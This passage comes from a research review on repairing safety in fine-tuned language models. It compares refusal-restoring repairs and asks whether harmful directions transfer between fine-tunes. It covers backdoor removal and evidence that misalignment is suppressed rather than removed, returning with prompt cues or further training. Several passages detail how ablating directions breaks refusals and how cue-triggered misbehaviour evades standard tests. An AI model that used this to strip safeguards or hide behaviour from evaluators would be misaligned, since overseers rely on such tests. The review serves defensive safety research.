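Their own method, SLDR, is more selective about which layers to retrain and when to apply the repair. They scale each layer's weights up and down and count refusals to find the layer that most strengthens refusal and the one that most weakens it. They then train a small adapter on just those two layers, using 100 safe answers. The adapter switches on only when a prompt's activations look more like those of known harmful prompts than those of harmless ones. In the same test, SLDR brought harmful answers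 down to 0.1% with almost no loss of accuracy. Accuracy holds up because harmless prompts go to the unrepaired model, but so does any harmful prompt that the filter misses.

Retraining looks less promising in a broader comparison. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used six fine-tuning methods to make models unsafe, then used the same six to repair them. The most effective repair was usually direct preference optimisation (DPO), which shows a model pairs of answers and trains it to favour the safer one. But DPO also reduced general ability the most, and it was not the most effective repair for models made unsafe with LoRA or a compressed variant of it. These are probably the most common cases, since LoRA is popular and needs little compute.

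Retraining sometimes made models less safe. Most attempts to corrupt Gemma-2-9B had little effect, and when Zhang, Li and colleagues tried to repair versions that were still largely intact, three of the six methods increased unsafe answers. Anyone repairing a model should therefore test it before deciding to retrain it. The researchers also put Llama-3.1-8B through five rounds of harm and repair. Each repair tended to leave slightly more unsafe behaviour than the one before, and general ability declined modestly.

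A single safe example may have worked so well for Zhang, He and colleagues because it was a clear refusal, whereas preference datasets often pair a bad answer with one that is only somewhat better. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that results differed greatly even between two such datasets, and were better with the one that was larger and covered more kinds of harm.

### The response-length objection

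Retraining can also appear to work for the wrong reason. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice for the same questions, then on the risky advice again. The risky advice produced emergent misalignment, and about 40 safe examples were enough to reverse most of it. The misalignment did not return when the risky training resumed, as if the brief repair had made the model resistant.

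The safe answers, however, were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, risky training made the repaired model misaligned again, which removed the evidence that the repair lasts. They also state in their abstract that rapid realignment largely disappears under this control. Their detailed results do not support so strong a claim, since the model trained on matched data still realigned soon after safe training began.

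The experiment used one model and tested it mainly on financial advice, although Rao and colleagues mention a similar pattern with medical advice. It was also about emergent misalignment, and lost refusals might behave differently. The same check would still be worth making for lost refusals, because the refusal that Zhang, He and colleagues used is two short sentences, probably much shorter than the harmful answers it was meant to counteract. A model could learn from it to be brief as well as to refuse.

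### What each repair needs

| Repair | What the repairer must have |
|---|---|
| Antidote | Harmful questions with harmful answers (2,000 in the main tests) |
| IRR | The base model, a copy trained to be harmful, and harmful questions with refusals |
| Curvature-aware restoration | Harmful examples and examples of the fine-tune's task |
| Safe LoRA, SPLoRA, CSULoRA | An aligned reference model and its unaligned counterpart |
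| NeWTral | A translator already trained for the same base model |
| One-example retraining | One harmful request with a refusal |
| DPO | Questions that each have a safer and a less safe answer |
| SLDR | The base model, 100 safe answers, sample prompts of both kinds, and a filter that runs alongside the model |

NeWTral is the natural choice for the hospital developer who has a medical adapter and no data, provided that someone has published a translator for the exact base model. A translator for the pre-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B, for example, is not made for the chat version. If there is no suitable translator, the developer can fall back on one-example retraining, since the example that Zhang, He and colleagues found is public. Finding a better example would require harmful data, task data and the original model.

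A fine-tuning service can meet every requirement in the table, but it may not need any of these repairs because it can mix safety examples into the training from the start. In Arazzi and colleagues' comparison, attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time with this approach and 10.5% of the time with NeWTral.

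## Does one direction fit many harmful fine-tunes?

The main attraction of subtraction is that a hosting platform could compute one harmful direction for a base model and subtract it from every fine-tune of that model, without knowing who trained each one or on what data. This would work only if harmful training always changed the base model in much the same way.

The evidence seems contradictory. Misaligned fine-tunes of the same model can shift its activations in nearly the same direction, but the weight changes that would make different adapters safe look almost unrelated to each other.

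### Cosines and chance

Researchers usually measure agreement between two vectors by their cosine similarity, the dot product divided by both lengths:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The cosine between two vectors ranges from 1 (the same direction) to −1 (opposite directions). In the earlier two-weight example, the true harm (0.6, 0.1) and the repairer's estimate (0.5, 0.2) have a cosine of 0.98.

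If a stand-in direction has cosine similarity c with the true harmful change, subtracting the best multiple of it leaves a fraction √(1 − c²) of the change's length. A cosine of 0.9 leaves 44%, 0.5 leaves 87%, and 0.03 leaves more than 99.9%.

What counts as a high cosine depends on the number of dimensions. Two random directions in n dimensions typically have a cosine within about 1/√n of zero, which is 0.014 for a residual stream of 5,120 numbers. A cosine of 0.2 is far above chance in that residual stream, though it would mean little in two dimensions. For adapters, the chance level is even lower. *Mostly Reading* (2026) compares 150 adapters, each trained on a different document, and reports a mean cosine of 0.0066. Cosines between random adapters of the same shape vary by only about 0.00002, so the similarity is real, but the trained adapters are almost at right angles.

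Similarity above chance between two fine-tunes is also not enough to show that they share a harmful direction, because both may move the model towards something unrelated to harm, such as shorter answers or a more confident tone.

### Sharing among misaligned fine-tunes

The strongest evidence for a common direction comes from research on emergent misalignment. Nadaf measured how three published LoRA fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports, each shifted the model's activations. After a component common to all three was removed, the shifts had a sharing index of 0.90 (0.84 to 0.94 across 24 layers). Random adapters matched to the real ones scored 0.11.

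The random adapters are a stricter baseline than pure chance, but they are not fine-tunes on harmless advice, so some of the 0.90 could reflect a shared style of giving advice. A second measurement makes style a less likely explanation. Nadaf had the unmodified model read identical answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing them as careful. The differences in activations gave a four-dimensional subspace for each of four domains, including code. On average, these subspaces overlapped by 51%, compared with 0.08% for random ones. About 82% of their common core lay outside a similar core for style.

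A platform could compute such a subspace from the base model before any harmful fine-tune existed. Projecting the subspace out of a misaligned model during inference removed about a third of the misalignment.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared parts instead of shared directions. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the same three kinds of advice and ranked 368 attention heads, which move information between tokens, by how far each pushed the model towards misalignment. Three heads ranked in the top five for all three fine-tunes. If the rankings were unrelated, the chance of even one such head would be about 1 in 1,000.

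They then replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the base model. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

| Fine-tune | No replacement | Top five heads | Random heads in the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. Putting one fine-tune's head outputs into another recovered between 59% and 119% of those heads' original effect on which of two prepared answers the model preferred. These tests used only nine prompts, the medical model had written all the prepared answers, and each dataset had only one training run. The results suggest that someone repairing a fine-tune could know in advance which heads to examine, but replacing a head's output requires running the base model alongside the fine-tune, unlike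 subtracting a fixed vector.

### Where sharing breaks down

A direction that causes misalignment in another model may not be the one a repairer needs to remove. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, extracted a misalignment direction from one Qwen2.5-32B model and added it to a second model that shared only its pre-training. Misaligned answers rose to 2.83%, compared with about 1.1% when random directions were added. The effect is small, but it appeared across all eight test questions, and adding a sentiment direction did not produce it.

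The same researchers compared the directions for four kinds of training data: insecure code, medical advice, financial advice and sports advice. They first whitened the activation space, rescaling it so that activations varied equally in every direction. Without whitening, unrelated directions can look alike. For example, if activations vary ten times as much along the first axis as along the second, the directions (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. Dividing the first coordinate by 10 to even out the variation gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine is 0.

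Whitening lowered the cosine between the financial and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04. The highest whitened cosine was 0.27, between code and medical advice, and the other five pairs ranged from 0.03 to 0.12. For comparison, repeating the code training with different random seeds gave directions with cosines of 0.75 to 0.84. All six pairs of fine-tunes were above the level for a direction unrelated to misalignment, so Drake and Eberstadt describe a partly shared subspace instead of one universal direction.

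This doesn't simply overturn Nadaf's result. Nadaf compared whole shifts in activations between LoRA fine-tunes, while Drake and Eberstadt compared the difference between misaligned and aligned answers, mostly in full fine-tunes. Nadaf's random adapters also shifted activations within the same unevenly stretched space, yet they scored only 0.11. Still, the two results differ so much that neither should be quoted as the single figure for how similar misaligned fine-tunes are.

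Removing one fine-tune's direction from another is a more useful test for someone repairing a model. On a medical fine-tune of Qwen2.5-32B, removing the model's own direction cut misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%. Removing the code direction did not fix the model, even though the code and medical directions overlapped the most. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that on Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, removing the insecure-code direction from a medical fine-tune increased misalignment, while removing the medical model's own direction reduced it.

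Both failures involved applying a direction learned from code to a model trained on advice. The more encouraging results from Nadaf and from Haseeb and Tahir come mostly from three similar advice datasets. A direction may therefore transfer well only between similar kinds of harmful data, which would limit its use on a model whose fine-tuning data is unknown.

A direction learned on one base model also can't be applied directly to another, because their activation spaces have different axes and often different sizes. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested four model families and fitted a linear map between each pair. The maps transferred misalignment directions better than chance in all twelve cases, but much better in some than in others. A platform would need at least a separate direction or a fitted map for each base model.

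### Do the weights tell a different story?

The main evidence against a common direction comes from the paired adapters that Arazzi and colleagues trained for NeWTral. The correction for each pair is the safe adapter minus the unsafe one. On Qwen2.5-7B, corrections for different domains had a mean cosine of 0.028, and none of the 5,488 comparisons exceeded 0.30. An unsafe adapter and its own safe version had a mean cosine of 0.207. Arazzi and colleagues conclude that no fixed direction can repair an arbitrary adapter.

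The measurement is sound, but LoRA adapters can have low cosine similarity even when they do the same thing. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) compares adapters trained on the same task with different random seeds. Their cosine similarity was 0.026, almost the same as the value between NeWTral's domains, yet they computed nearly the same function. LoRA starts from a random matrix A, which changes little during training, so runs with different seeds respond to different combinations of inputs even if they learn the same task.

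The toy adapter from the first section shows how this can happen. Keep B = (1, 2) as a column and pair it with two different versions of A:

$$BA_1=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad BA_2=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}$$

These updates are at right angles as lists of four weights, but both add (1, 2) to the output when the input is (1, 1). *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) reports this pattern in a real model. Training with two different seeds gave updates with cosines between 0.07 and 0.36, depending on the learning rate. The updates' main output directions agreed at 0.99, but their main input directions at only 0.07.

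Subtraction can therefore work even when the cosine is low. If a fine-tune contains BA₁ and the repairer subtracts BA₂, the two cancel for the input (1, 1), even though their cosine is zero. For the input (1, 0), only BA₂ has any effect, so subtracting it adds an error of (−1, −2). A stand-in can thus undo the harm on the inputs that matter while adding errors on others. This may help explain why a single RESTA vector made five different fine-tunes safer.

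The NeWTral comparison lacks a pair of corrections for the *same* domain, trained with different seeds. If their cosine were also about 0.03, the result would not be evidence of differences between domains. The 0.207 figure can't serve as this control because it compares whole adapters from the same domain, not corrections. A small positive cosine also doesn't prove by itself that a safety mechanism is shared. *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* (2026) shows, in a simplified model of training, that separate runs on one task all make some progress along the same initial gradient, which is enough to make their average cosine positive.

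The results from NeWTral's aggressive network also weaken the conclusion that every domain needs a different correction. The adapters it produced for different domains had a mean cosine similarity of 0.909, compared with 0.085 for adapters that had real safety training. Moving many adapters toward a common point can therefore make them safe, but they lose much of their skill.

Arazzi and colleagues reconcile the two sides by proposing that safety has a shared effect on activations but comes from different weight changes in each domain. They took the refusal direction from the base model and measured how far NeWTral moved a repaired adapter's activations along it. At the last layer measured, activations moved by 36.7 units on harmful prompts and 6.1 on harmless questions from the adapter's field. This supports the proposal, but only for one direction chosen in advance. It doesn't show how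 much of the total shift lies along that direction, or whether the rest is common to all domains.

Other evidence suggests that the divide between activations and weights is less clear-cut. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), pruning weights identified from one harmful domain before fine-tuning on another often reduced the emergent misalignment that the fine-tuning would have caused. So harmful fine-tunes may depend on some of the same weights even if they change them in different directions. This is more useful for prevention than for subtraction, which requires knowing the direction of the change as well as which weights are involved.

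*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) compares the main directions of several kinds of weight update. The overlap between alignment training and harmful training was not the strongest in any layer of any model tested, so harmful training apparently doesn't just reverse safety training. This matters for Safe LoRA, which filters adapters using the developer's own safety training.

Weight changes from separate LoRA runs look unrelated, largely because of how LoRA is initialized. Activations are a better place to look for what fine-tunes have in common. Similar fine-tunes share a good deal in their activations, and dissimilar ones share much less.

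### How many directions refusal needs

Every fine-tune of a safety-trained model starts with that model's refusal behaviour, so the original model is a natural source for a fixed direction to restore lost refusals. SPECTRA relies on this when it takes the refusal direction from the base model. But if refusal depends on several directions, restoring one may not be enough.

In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, Winninger (2026) tested this by removing directions from intact models and counting how many harmful requests the models then answered. To find the directions, Winninger fitted a predictor that separates harmful from harmless prompts and took the directions along which its output changed fastest. The table shows attack success by number of directions removed.

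| Model | None | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 77% | 75% | 96% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20% | 73% | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2% | 52% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 20% | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0% | 6% | 17% | 19% |

The simpler difference-in-means direction did no better on the two largest models, reaching 7% and 6%. Removing up to ten random directions from those models had no effect, so general damage doesn't explain the results.

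Model size, which Winninger gives as the reason for the pattern, can't fully explain it. One direction was enough for Qwen2.5-7B but far from enough for Qwen3-8B, which is only slightly larger. The Qwen3 models also write out long reasoning before answering and were trained differently, and either difference could matter. Even with five directions, Qwen3-14B still refused most requests, so either its refusals depend on more directions or the method missed the important ones.

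The result is also stronger evidence about breaking refusals than about repairing them. When Winninger added directions to Qwen3-8B, the first made the model refuse harmless requests. The second caused some refusals but soon made the model produce nonsense, and the third and fourth did almost nothing. Someone repairing a model may therefore gain little from adding back more than the first direction, even though an attacker would need to remove them all.

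A fixed repair could use several directions, since a platform could store five as easily as one, but the same set would have to work across fine-tunes. Lee and colleagues' results suggest it might not, because adding back a single direction largely restored refusals in OLMo-2-13B but not in Llama or Yi.

### Backdoors

Removing one backdoor can weaken others, which suggests that backdoors may share a direction even though each attacker chooses a trigger and a behaviour.

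In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) trained a backdoored image classifier and a clean one on the same task, then subtracted the clean weights from the backdoored ones to get a backdoor vector. Their defence, IBVS, builds such a vector from a simple trigger chosen by the defender and subtracts it from a model that may contain someone else's backdoor. They tested it on merges of ten CLIP fine-tunes, one of which contained the BadMerging attack.

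Subtracting the better of two stand-in vectors lowered attack success from 27.3% to 16.6% on one dataset and from 84.0% to 65.3% on another, while accuracy on clean images fell by at most 0.3 points. The defence therefore transferred to an unknown backdoor, but the stronger attack kept most of its success rate. The defence barely helped against an attack that combined several backdoor vectors into one, lowering its success from 97.2% to 89.2% and from 99.99% to 99.89%.

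The similarity between backdoor vectors probably comes from the base model. BadMerging searches for triggers that exploit weaknesses already present in CLIP, so different attackers tend to find similar triggers. Backdoor vectors from BadMerging had cosine similarities of 0.60 to 0.72, compared with 0.39 to 0.47 for vectors from fixed triggers. But ordinary task vectors for the same datasets had cosine similarities of 0.54 to 0.56, which means that much of the similarity is not specific to backdoors.

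The best test in language models comes from *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026), which planted eight backdoors in each of several models. Two backdoors switched the language to French or German, two made the text positive or negative, two changed it to upper or lower case, and two produced a fixed sentence. The researchers then trained each model to ignore one trigger and tested the other seven.

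On Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Removing a fixed-sentence backdoor left the French one almost intact, and the fixed-sentence backdoors remained after nearly every attempt to remove a backdoor of another class. Training on the same kind of text without triggers removed none of the backdoors, so ordinary forgetting does not explain the suppression.

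To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues measured how far each removal moved the activations of every attention head and other component on inputs with a given trigger. They then added up the differences between two removals:

$$\text{distance}_{ij}=\sum_{\ell}\left|\bar d_i^{(\ell)}-\bar d_j^{(\ell)}\right|$$

Here $\bar d_i^{(\ell)}$ is the average movement of component ℓ when the researchers remove backdoor i. Removing one backdoor weakened another more when the components moved by amounts closer to those needed to remove the other, with a rank correlation of 0.93 on Llama-3.1-8B. The measure compares only how far each component moved, not the direction. It also requires the trigger, so a defender couldn't use it to predict whether an unknown backdoor would disappear.

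Each of the eight triggers consisted of three rare words. The models may have learned to ignore strings like these, and a backdoor triggered by an ordinary phrase or topic might survive.

Other defences also work better when the defender knows what kind of backdoor to expect. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes planting a backdoor and then removing it, in the hope that this also removes a hidden one. This worked when both backdoors had the same purpose, such as causing refusals or bypassing them, but the defender had to know that purpose. *Plato's Form* (2026) uses a pool of known backdoor vectors and reports better repairs when the pool includes vectors related to the model's likely task. For backdoors, then, a library of directions sorted by behaviour looks more realistic than one universal direction.

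### An experiment that would settle it

The most informative experiment would take a direction from one fine-tune and use it to repair many others of the same base model. Let h_j be the harm rate of fine-tune j before repair, and h_j^(i) its rate after removing the direction learned from fine-tune i. A transfer score is then

$$T_{ij}=\frac{h_j-h_j^{(i)}}{h_j-h_j^{(j)}}$$

A score of 1 means another model's direction works as well as the fine-tune's own. A score of 0 means it does nothing, and a negative score means it makes the model worse. The code direction would score about 0 on Drake and Eberstadt's medical model and below 0 on the medical fine-tune of Olmo. If a model's own direction doesn't help either, the score is meaningless, and that failure should be reported separately.

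The fine-tunes should differ in one respect at a time: random seed, dataset, type of harm, or training method (LoRA or full fine-tuning). Runs that differ only in seed would show the best transfer one could expect. Subtracting directions learned from harmless fine-tunes would show how much of the benefit comes from undoing fine-tuning in general. The researchers should also choose the direction and its strength before testing on models from publishers they hadn't used, and measure the models' capabilities as well as harm.

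Existing collections of fine-tunes are large enough to test whether one direction fits many of them. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines 121 fine-tunes of Qwen3-14B and 92 of Gemma-3-12B. In many categories of misalignment, the variation between fine-tunes was larger than the average change from the base model. The test would therefore cover a varied set, but many of these fine-tunes may not be harmful enough to need repair.

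Scores near 1 across unfamiliar publishers would justify using one direction per base model. If scores were high only within each type of harm, a small library of directions would make more sense, along with a way to tell which one a model needs. If only a fine-tune's own direction worked, each model would need its own repair.

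## Is the harm removed or only suppressed?

A repaired model can pass a standard test even if the repair only suppressed the harmful behaviour. Sceptics have good reason to suspect that the behaviour is still there. If emergent misalignment comes from strengthening a bad character that the base model could already imitate, weakening the character again doesn't remove the ability to play it. A prompt that resembles the fine-tuning data, a small push to the activations, or a little more training might bring the behaviour back. People who download open-weight models write their own prompts and often fine-tune the models again, so at least the first and last of these will happen in ordinary use.

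Taken too far, this argument also applies to models that nobody has tampered with. When Nadaf added the persona subspace to the activations of the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the share of misaligned answers rose from zero to 45.4% as the strength of the intervention increased. A random vector of the same size had no effect. A repaired fine-tune shouldn't have to withstand an intervention that its own base model can't, so a fair standard for removal is that harmful behavior should be no easier to induce in the repaired model than in a safe base model.

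### Taking out the persona subspace

Nadaf tried several repairs using this subspace. The mildest leaves the weights unchanged and projects the subspace out of the activations while the model writes its answer. On a misaligned fine-tune, this removed 36.0% of the misalignment, with a 95% interval from 16.6% to 51.9%. Projecting out a random subspace removed none of it.

The same projection prevented misalignment completely when Nadaf applied it throughout fine-tuning, so the subspace seems to matter more while the behaviour is forming than afterwards. Nadaf can't tell whether the remaining two thirds reaches the output by other routes or whether the projection was too weak. Drake and Eberstadt have some evidence that the number of layers matters. Removing their medical fine-tune's own direction at every layer left 3.1% of answers misaligned, against 9.8% when they removed it only at the best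 group of layers. But removing it at every layer also made answers less coherent, which by itself lowers the number counted as misaligned.

For the repairs that edit weights, Nadaf sampled no answers and measured a margin instead. Each prompt came with two answers prepared in advance, a misaligned one a⁺ and an aligned one a⁻ of similar length:

$$m=\log p(a^{+}\mid\text{prompt})-\log p(a^{-}\mid\text{prompt})$$

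When the margin m rises by 1, the misaligned answer becomes about 2.7 times as likely relative to the aligned one. The margin shows shifts too small to change the count of misaligned answers, but it can also rise a lot in a model that still never gives the misaligned answer.

Nadaf then subtracted, from each of the three published fine-tunes on bad advice, the part of the weight change that writes along the persona directions. This failed to selectively reduce broad misalignment in any of the three, because the subtracted part was only 0.3% of the weight change. Twelve random directions out of 5,120 would hold about 0.2%, so fine-tuning had barely changed what the weights write along the persona directions.

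A fine-tune can change an early layer's output, which makes a later layer write more along the persona direction even though that later layer is unchanged. Chhabra and colleagues found a similar effect with refusal, where most of the lost signal came from earlier layers.

Nadaf used another edit to test whether misalignment can be separated from the harmless ability to portray a villain on request. Nadaf found a direction for each in the original model, then ablated the part of the misalignment direction that it did not share with the villain direction. The margin for misaligned answers fell by 0.23, and the margin for portraying villains fell by 0.46. The edit therefore reduced the ability to portray villains more than it reduced misalignment, although the difference was within the noise.

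### The re-formation test

Nadaf's most useful contribution is a way to check whether an edit has made a behaviour harder to produce. It has five steps:

1. Edit the weights. Nadaf projected twelve persona directions out of six matrices, the two that write to the residual stream at each of layers 18, 24 and 30.
2. Push the activations h at those layers along the harmful direction:

$$h\leftarrow h+\alpha\,s\,u$$

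Here u is the direction scaled to length 1, s is the typical size of activations at that layer, and α is the dose. Nadaf used doses from 0 to 0.30 because larger ones made the text incoherent.

3. At each dose, measure how far the margin has risen above the same model's margin at dose zero. The onset is the smallest dose at which the average rise passes a fixed threshold, which Nadaf set at 4. Fit a line to the rises to get a slope.
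4. Do the same with the unedited model. If the edit removed the behaviour, the edited model should have a later onset or a flatter slope.
5. Search for the harmful direction again in the edited model, in case the behaviour has moved. Measure how much of the new direction lies inside the subspace that the edit cleared, and push along it too. A random direction serves as a control.

| Model | Direction of the push | Onset dose | Slope |
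|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | Persona | 0.15 | 62.9 |
| Edited | Persona | 0.15 | 76.4 |
| Edited | Persona, found again after the edit | 0.15 | 76.1 |
| Edited | Random | Never reached | 1.1 |

The edited model responded at the same dose as before, and slightly more steeply. About 97% of the direction that Nadaf found again after the edit lay inside the cleared subspace, compared with less than 0.1% expected by chance. No training followed the edit, so the weights had not changed back. The 97% figure describes activations, and the other 45 layers could still write along the directions that the edit had blocked in three layers.

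The push also bypasses the edited matrices by directly adding the persona direction, which they no longer write. Later layers still read that direction and respond to it as before. An edit that only stops some layers from writing along a direction will probably fail this test. That would be a fair result, because the direction will still have its old effect if anything else supplies it.

However, Nadaf edited the original Qwen, which had never had any harmful training. The result shows that the edit didn't remove a disposition the base model already had. It doesn't show a repaired fine-tune relapsing. To test a repair, one would run the same test on the base model, the harmful fine-tune and the repaired version. If the base had an onset of 0.15 and the harmful fine-tune 0.075, a repair would have removed what the fine-tune added, at least by this measure, if the onset returned to 0.15, but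 not if the model still responded at 0.075.

Nadaf's negative results are also narrower than the paper's claim that weight editing after training is no defence "in any basis tried". They come from a single 14-billion-parameter model. All three weight edits took directions from the activations and applied them unchanged to the weights, so the three failures are largely the same result.

A more promising target is the eight-dimensional "write core" that Nadaf built from the weight changes of the three published fine-tunes. Those changes are about a hundred times more concentrated in this core than chance would predict. Nadaf restricted the core during training but never edited it afterwards. Lee and colleagues restored most refusals by removing the largest directions in the weight difference, so the same method is worth trying on misalignment before giving up on subtraction.

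### Behaviour that returns with a cue

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a clean test result can mislead. The paper studies three interventions: diluting harmful training data with benign data, training a harmful model further on benign data, and inoculation prompting, which adds to the training prompts an instruction that requests or excuses the bad behaviour. With such an instruction, a model can fit the data without learning to behave badly in general. None of the three interventions is a subtraction method.

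All three worked on standard questions. Misaligned answers then reappeared when the prompt shared some feature with the harmful training data.

| Training | Model | Cue | Without cue | With cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes, 20% of them poisonous fish dishes | GPT-4o | The user is bored on a fishing trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% benign chat | GPT-4o | Answer as a Python string | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
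| 20% insecure code, 80% benign chat | GPT-4.1 | Answer as a Python string | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 benign chats | GPT-4o | Answer as a Python string | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | The request is for a class | Near 0% | 7.1% |

The harm triggered by the cue was as broad as ordinary emergent misalignment. For example, a model trained on poisonous fish recipes gave bad advice about making money at sea, which has nothing to do with food. The problem also didn't show up on general checks. The fish-recipe model did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

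Inoculation prompting produced the least predictable cues. In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included answers matching Hitler's biography, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, seven of the ten models gave their name as Hitler at most 1% of the time, compared with 31% for models trained without the instruction. When the instruction was present, the models gave that name almost every time. Some also gave it when told never to adopt unexpected characters. With a different inoculation prompt, only close imitations of that prompt worked as cues, so the pattern varies a lot with the wording.

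Two changes to the training data reduced misalignment under the inoculation prompt. Training GPT-4.1 on its own false answers to trivia questions, rather than another model's, lowered the rate from 21.6% to 11.6%. Including the written reasoning behind the answers lowered it from 18.4% to 3.1% for DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model.

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that harmful training teaches a model both a general tendency to misbehave and a habit of misbehaving in contexts like the training data. The interventions weaken the general tendency but don't necessarily erase the habit.

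Of these results, only the further training on benign chats resembles a repair, because it starts from a finished harmful model. It also left by far the least misalignment. With the cue present, one answer in 250 was still misaligned, about ten times the rate without the cue, and these answers came from only two of the eight questions. The rates above 20% come from models that learned from mixed data, so they don't measure how often repairs fail.

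The explanation does carry over to subtraction. A direction found by comparing answers to ordinary questions will mostly capture the general tendency, and could miss a habit that appears only with the cue. But subtraction applies to every prompt, while further training mainly affects contexts like those in its data, so subtraction might do better. Nadaf tried an inoculation-style prompt on the edited Qwen, but the paper reports the result inconsistently. The margin passed the onset threshold according to the main text, but not according to the appendix.

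The same effect appears in small open-weight models. In *ContextLift*, Mai and Kaczér (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on bad security, legal or medical advice, with general safety examples mixed in. On standard questions, only 1.9%, 2.9% and 5.6% of answers were misaligned, respectively. Adding one sentence that placed the user in the same field raised these rates to 18.9%, 41.9% and 58.2%. A sentence about an unrelated everyday matter had a much smaller effect.

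Mai and Kaczér blame the safety examples. Medical situations appeared in the data only with bad answers, so the model learned to give bad answers when it saw one. When they copied sentences from the fine-tuning prompts into half of the safety examples, the rates with a cue fell to 2.6%, 6.1% and 12.8%. They did this during the original training, but someone repairing a model by retraining could likewise use safe examples from the fine-tune's own field.

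Clean data can even make a hidden behaviour stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned examples with little effect on their own could create a backdoor when the training set also contained clean examples of the same kind. They argue that the contrast with clean examples lets the model connect the unwanted behaviour with the trigger. The language models were small, and the researchers mixed in the clean data from the start, so the result doesn't show that retraining a finished model on clean data would plant a backdoor. It does mean that a platform can't rule out a backdoor by testing the suspicious part of a fine-tune's data separately.

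### Behaviour that returns with training

A repair may also fail when someone trains the model again. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B on insecure code until 29.5% of its answers to standard questions were misaligned. They repaired the model in several ways, then resumed the insecure-code training.

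| Repair | Misaligned after repair | After 18,000 more insecure-code examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on safe answers | 3.83% | 14.82% |
| GRPO | 3.15% | 6.28% |
| PEARL | 1.02% | Under 2% |

GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning, which here rewarded answers that a judge model scored as aligned. PEARL, the method He and colleagues propose, also trains the model to recover by starting some answers partway through a misaligned response and rewarding the model for returning to an aligned one.

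Fine-tuning and GRPO looked about equally effective until the insecure code was reintroduced, so the rate right after a repair is a poor guide to how long the repair will last. But PEARL's result is hard to reconcile with the view that repairs after training only ever hide a behaviour temporarily. The rebound to 14.82% is also ambiguous. Insecure code had made the original model misaligned, so some of the rebound may be new learning rather than the return of hidden behaviour.

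Harmless training is a better test of whether the harm was removed or only suppressed, because it can't teach the behaviour again. After 6,000 examples of unrelated reasoning, the repaired insecure-code models barely changed. He and colleagues also trained GPT-OSS-20B to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint. In that model, the same harmless training roughly doubled the cheating rate, from 5.9% to 11.1% after fine-tuning and from 2.0% to 4.1% after PEARL.

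In a starker example from *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), researchers edited a model's weights so that it no longer produced a memorised secret. Fifty steps of training on other text didn't bring the secret back, but after the most easily reversed edit, a single step of training on the secret itself was enough to restore it. A classifier could also read the secret from the edited model's activations throughout.

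The number of steps a model needs to relearn something means little without a comparison, since a model can also learn a new secret quickly. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes a suitable design. The researchers trained a bilingual model on only one of its languages, then compared how fast it relearned the other with how fast a model that had seen only one language learned it. If the bilingual model is faster, it had retained some of the lost language.

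### When pushing back makes it worse

Drake and Eberstadt found that opposing a harmful direction during fine-tuning can strengthen it. They fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice while steering the activations away from the harmful persona direction. Over three runs, misaligned answers averaged 24.2% without steering and 49.7% with it. Steering along random directions produced rates between 15.5% and 19.4%, so the increase was specific to the persona direction.

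Their explanation is that training compensates for the steering. Suppose fitting the bad advice takes a persona component of 3, and steering subtracts 2. Training then has to build a component of 5 into the weights, and all 5 remain when the steering stops. Chen and colleagues had used the reverse to prevent unwanted traits. They added the direction during training so that training had to build less of it into the weights.

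Projection should not have the same effect, because it sets the component to zero regardless of what the weights produce. This may be why projection during training worked in Nadaf's experiment while steering backfired in Drake and Eberstadt's, although the two experiments also differed in model size and training method.

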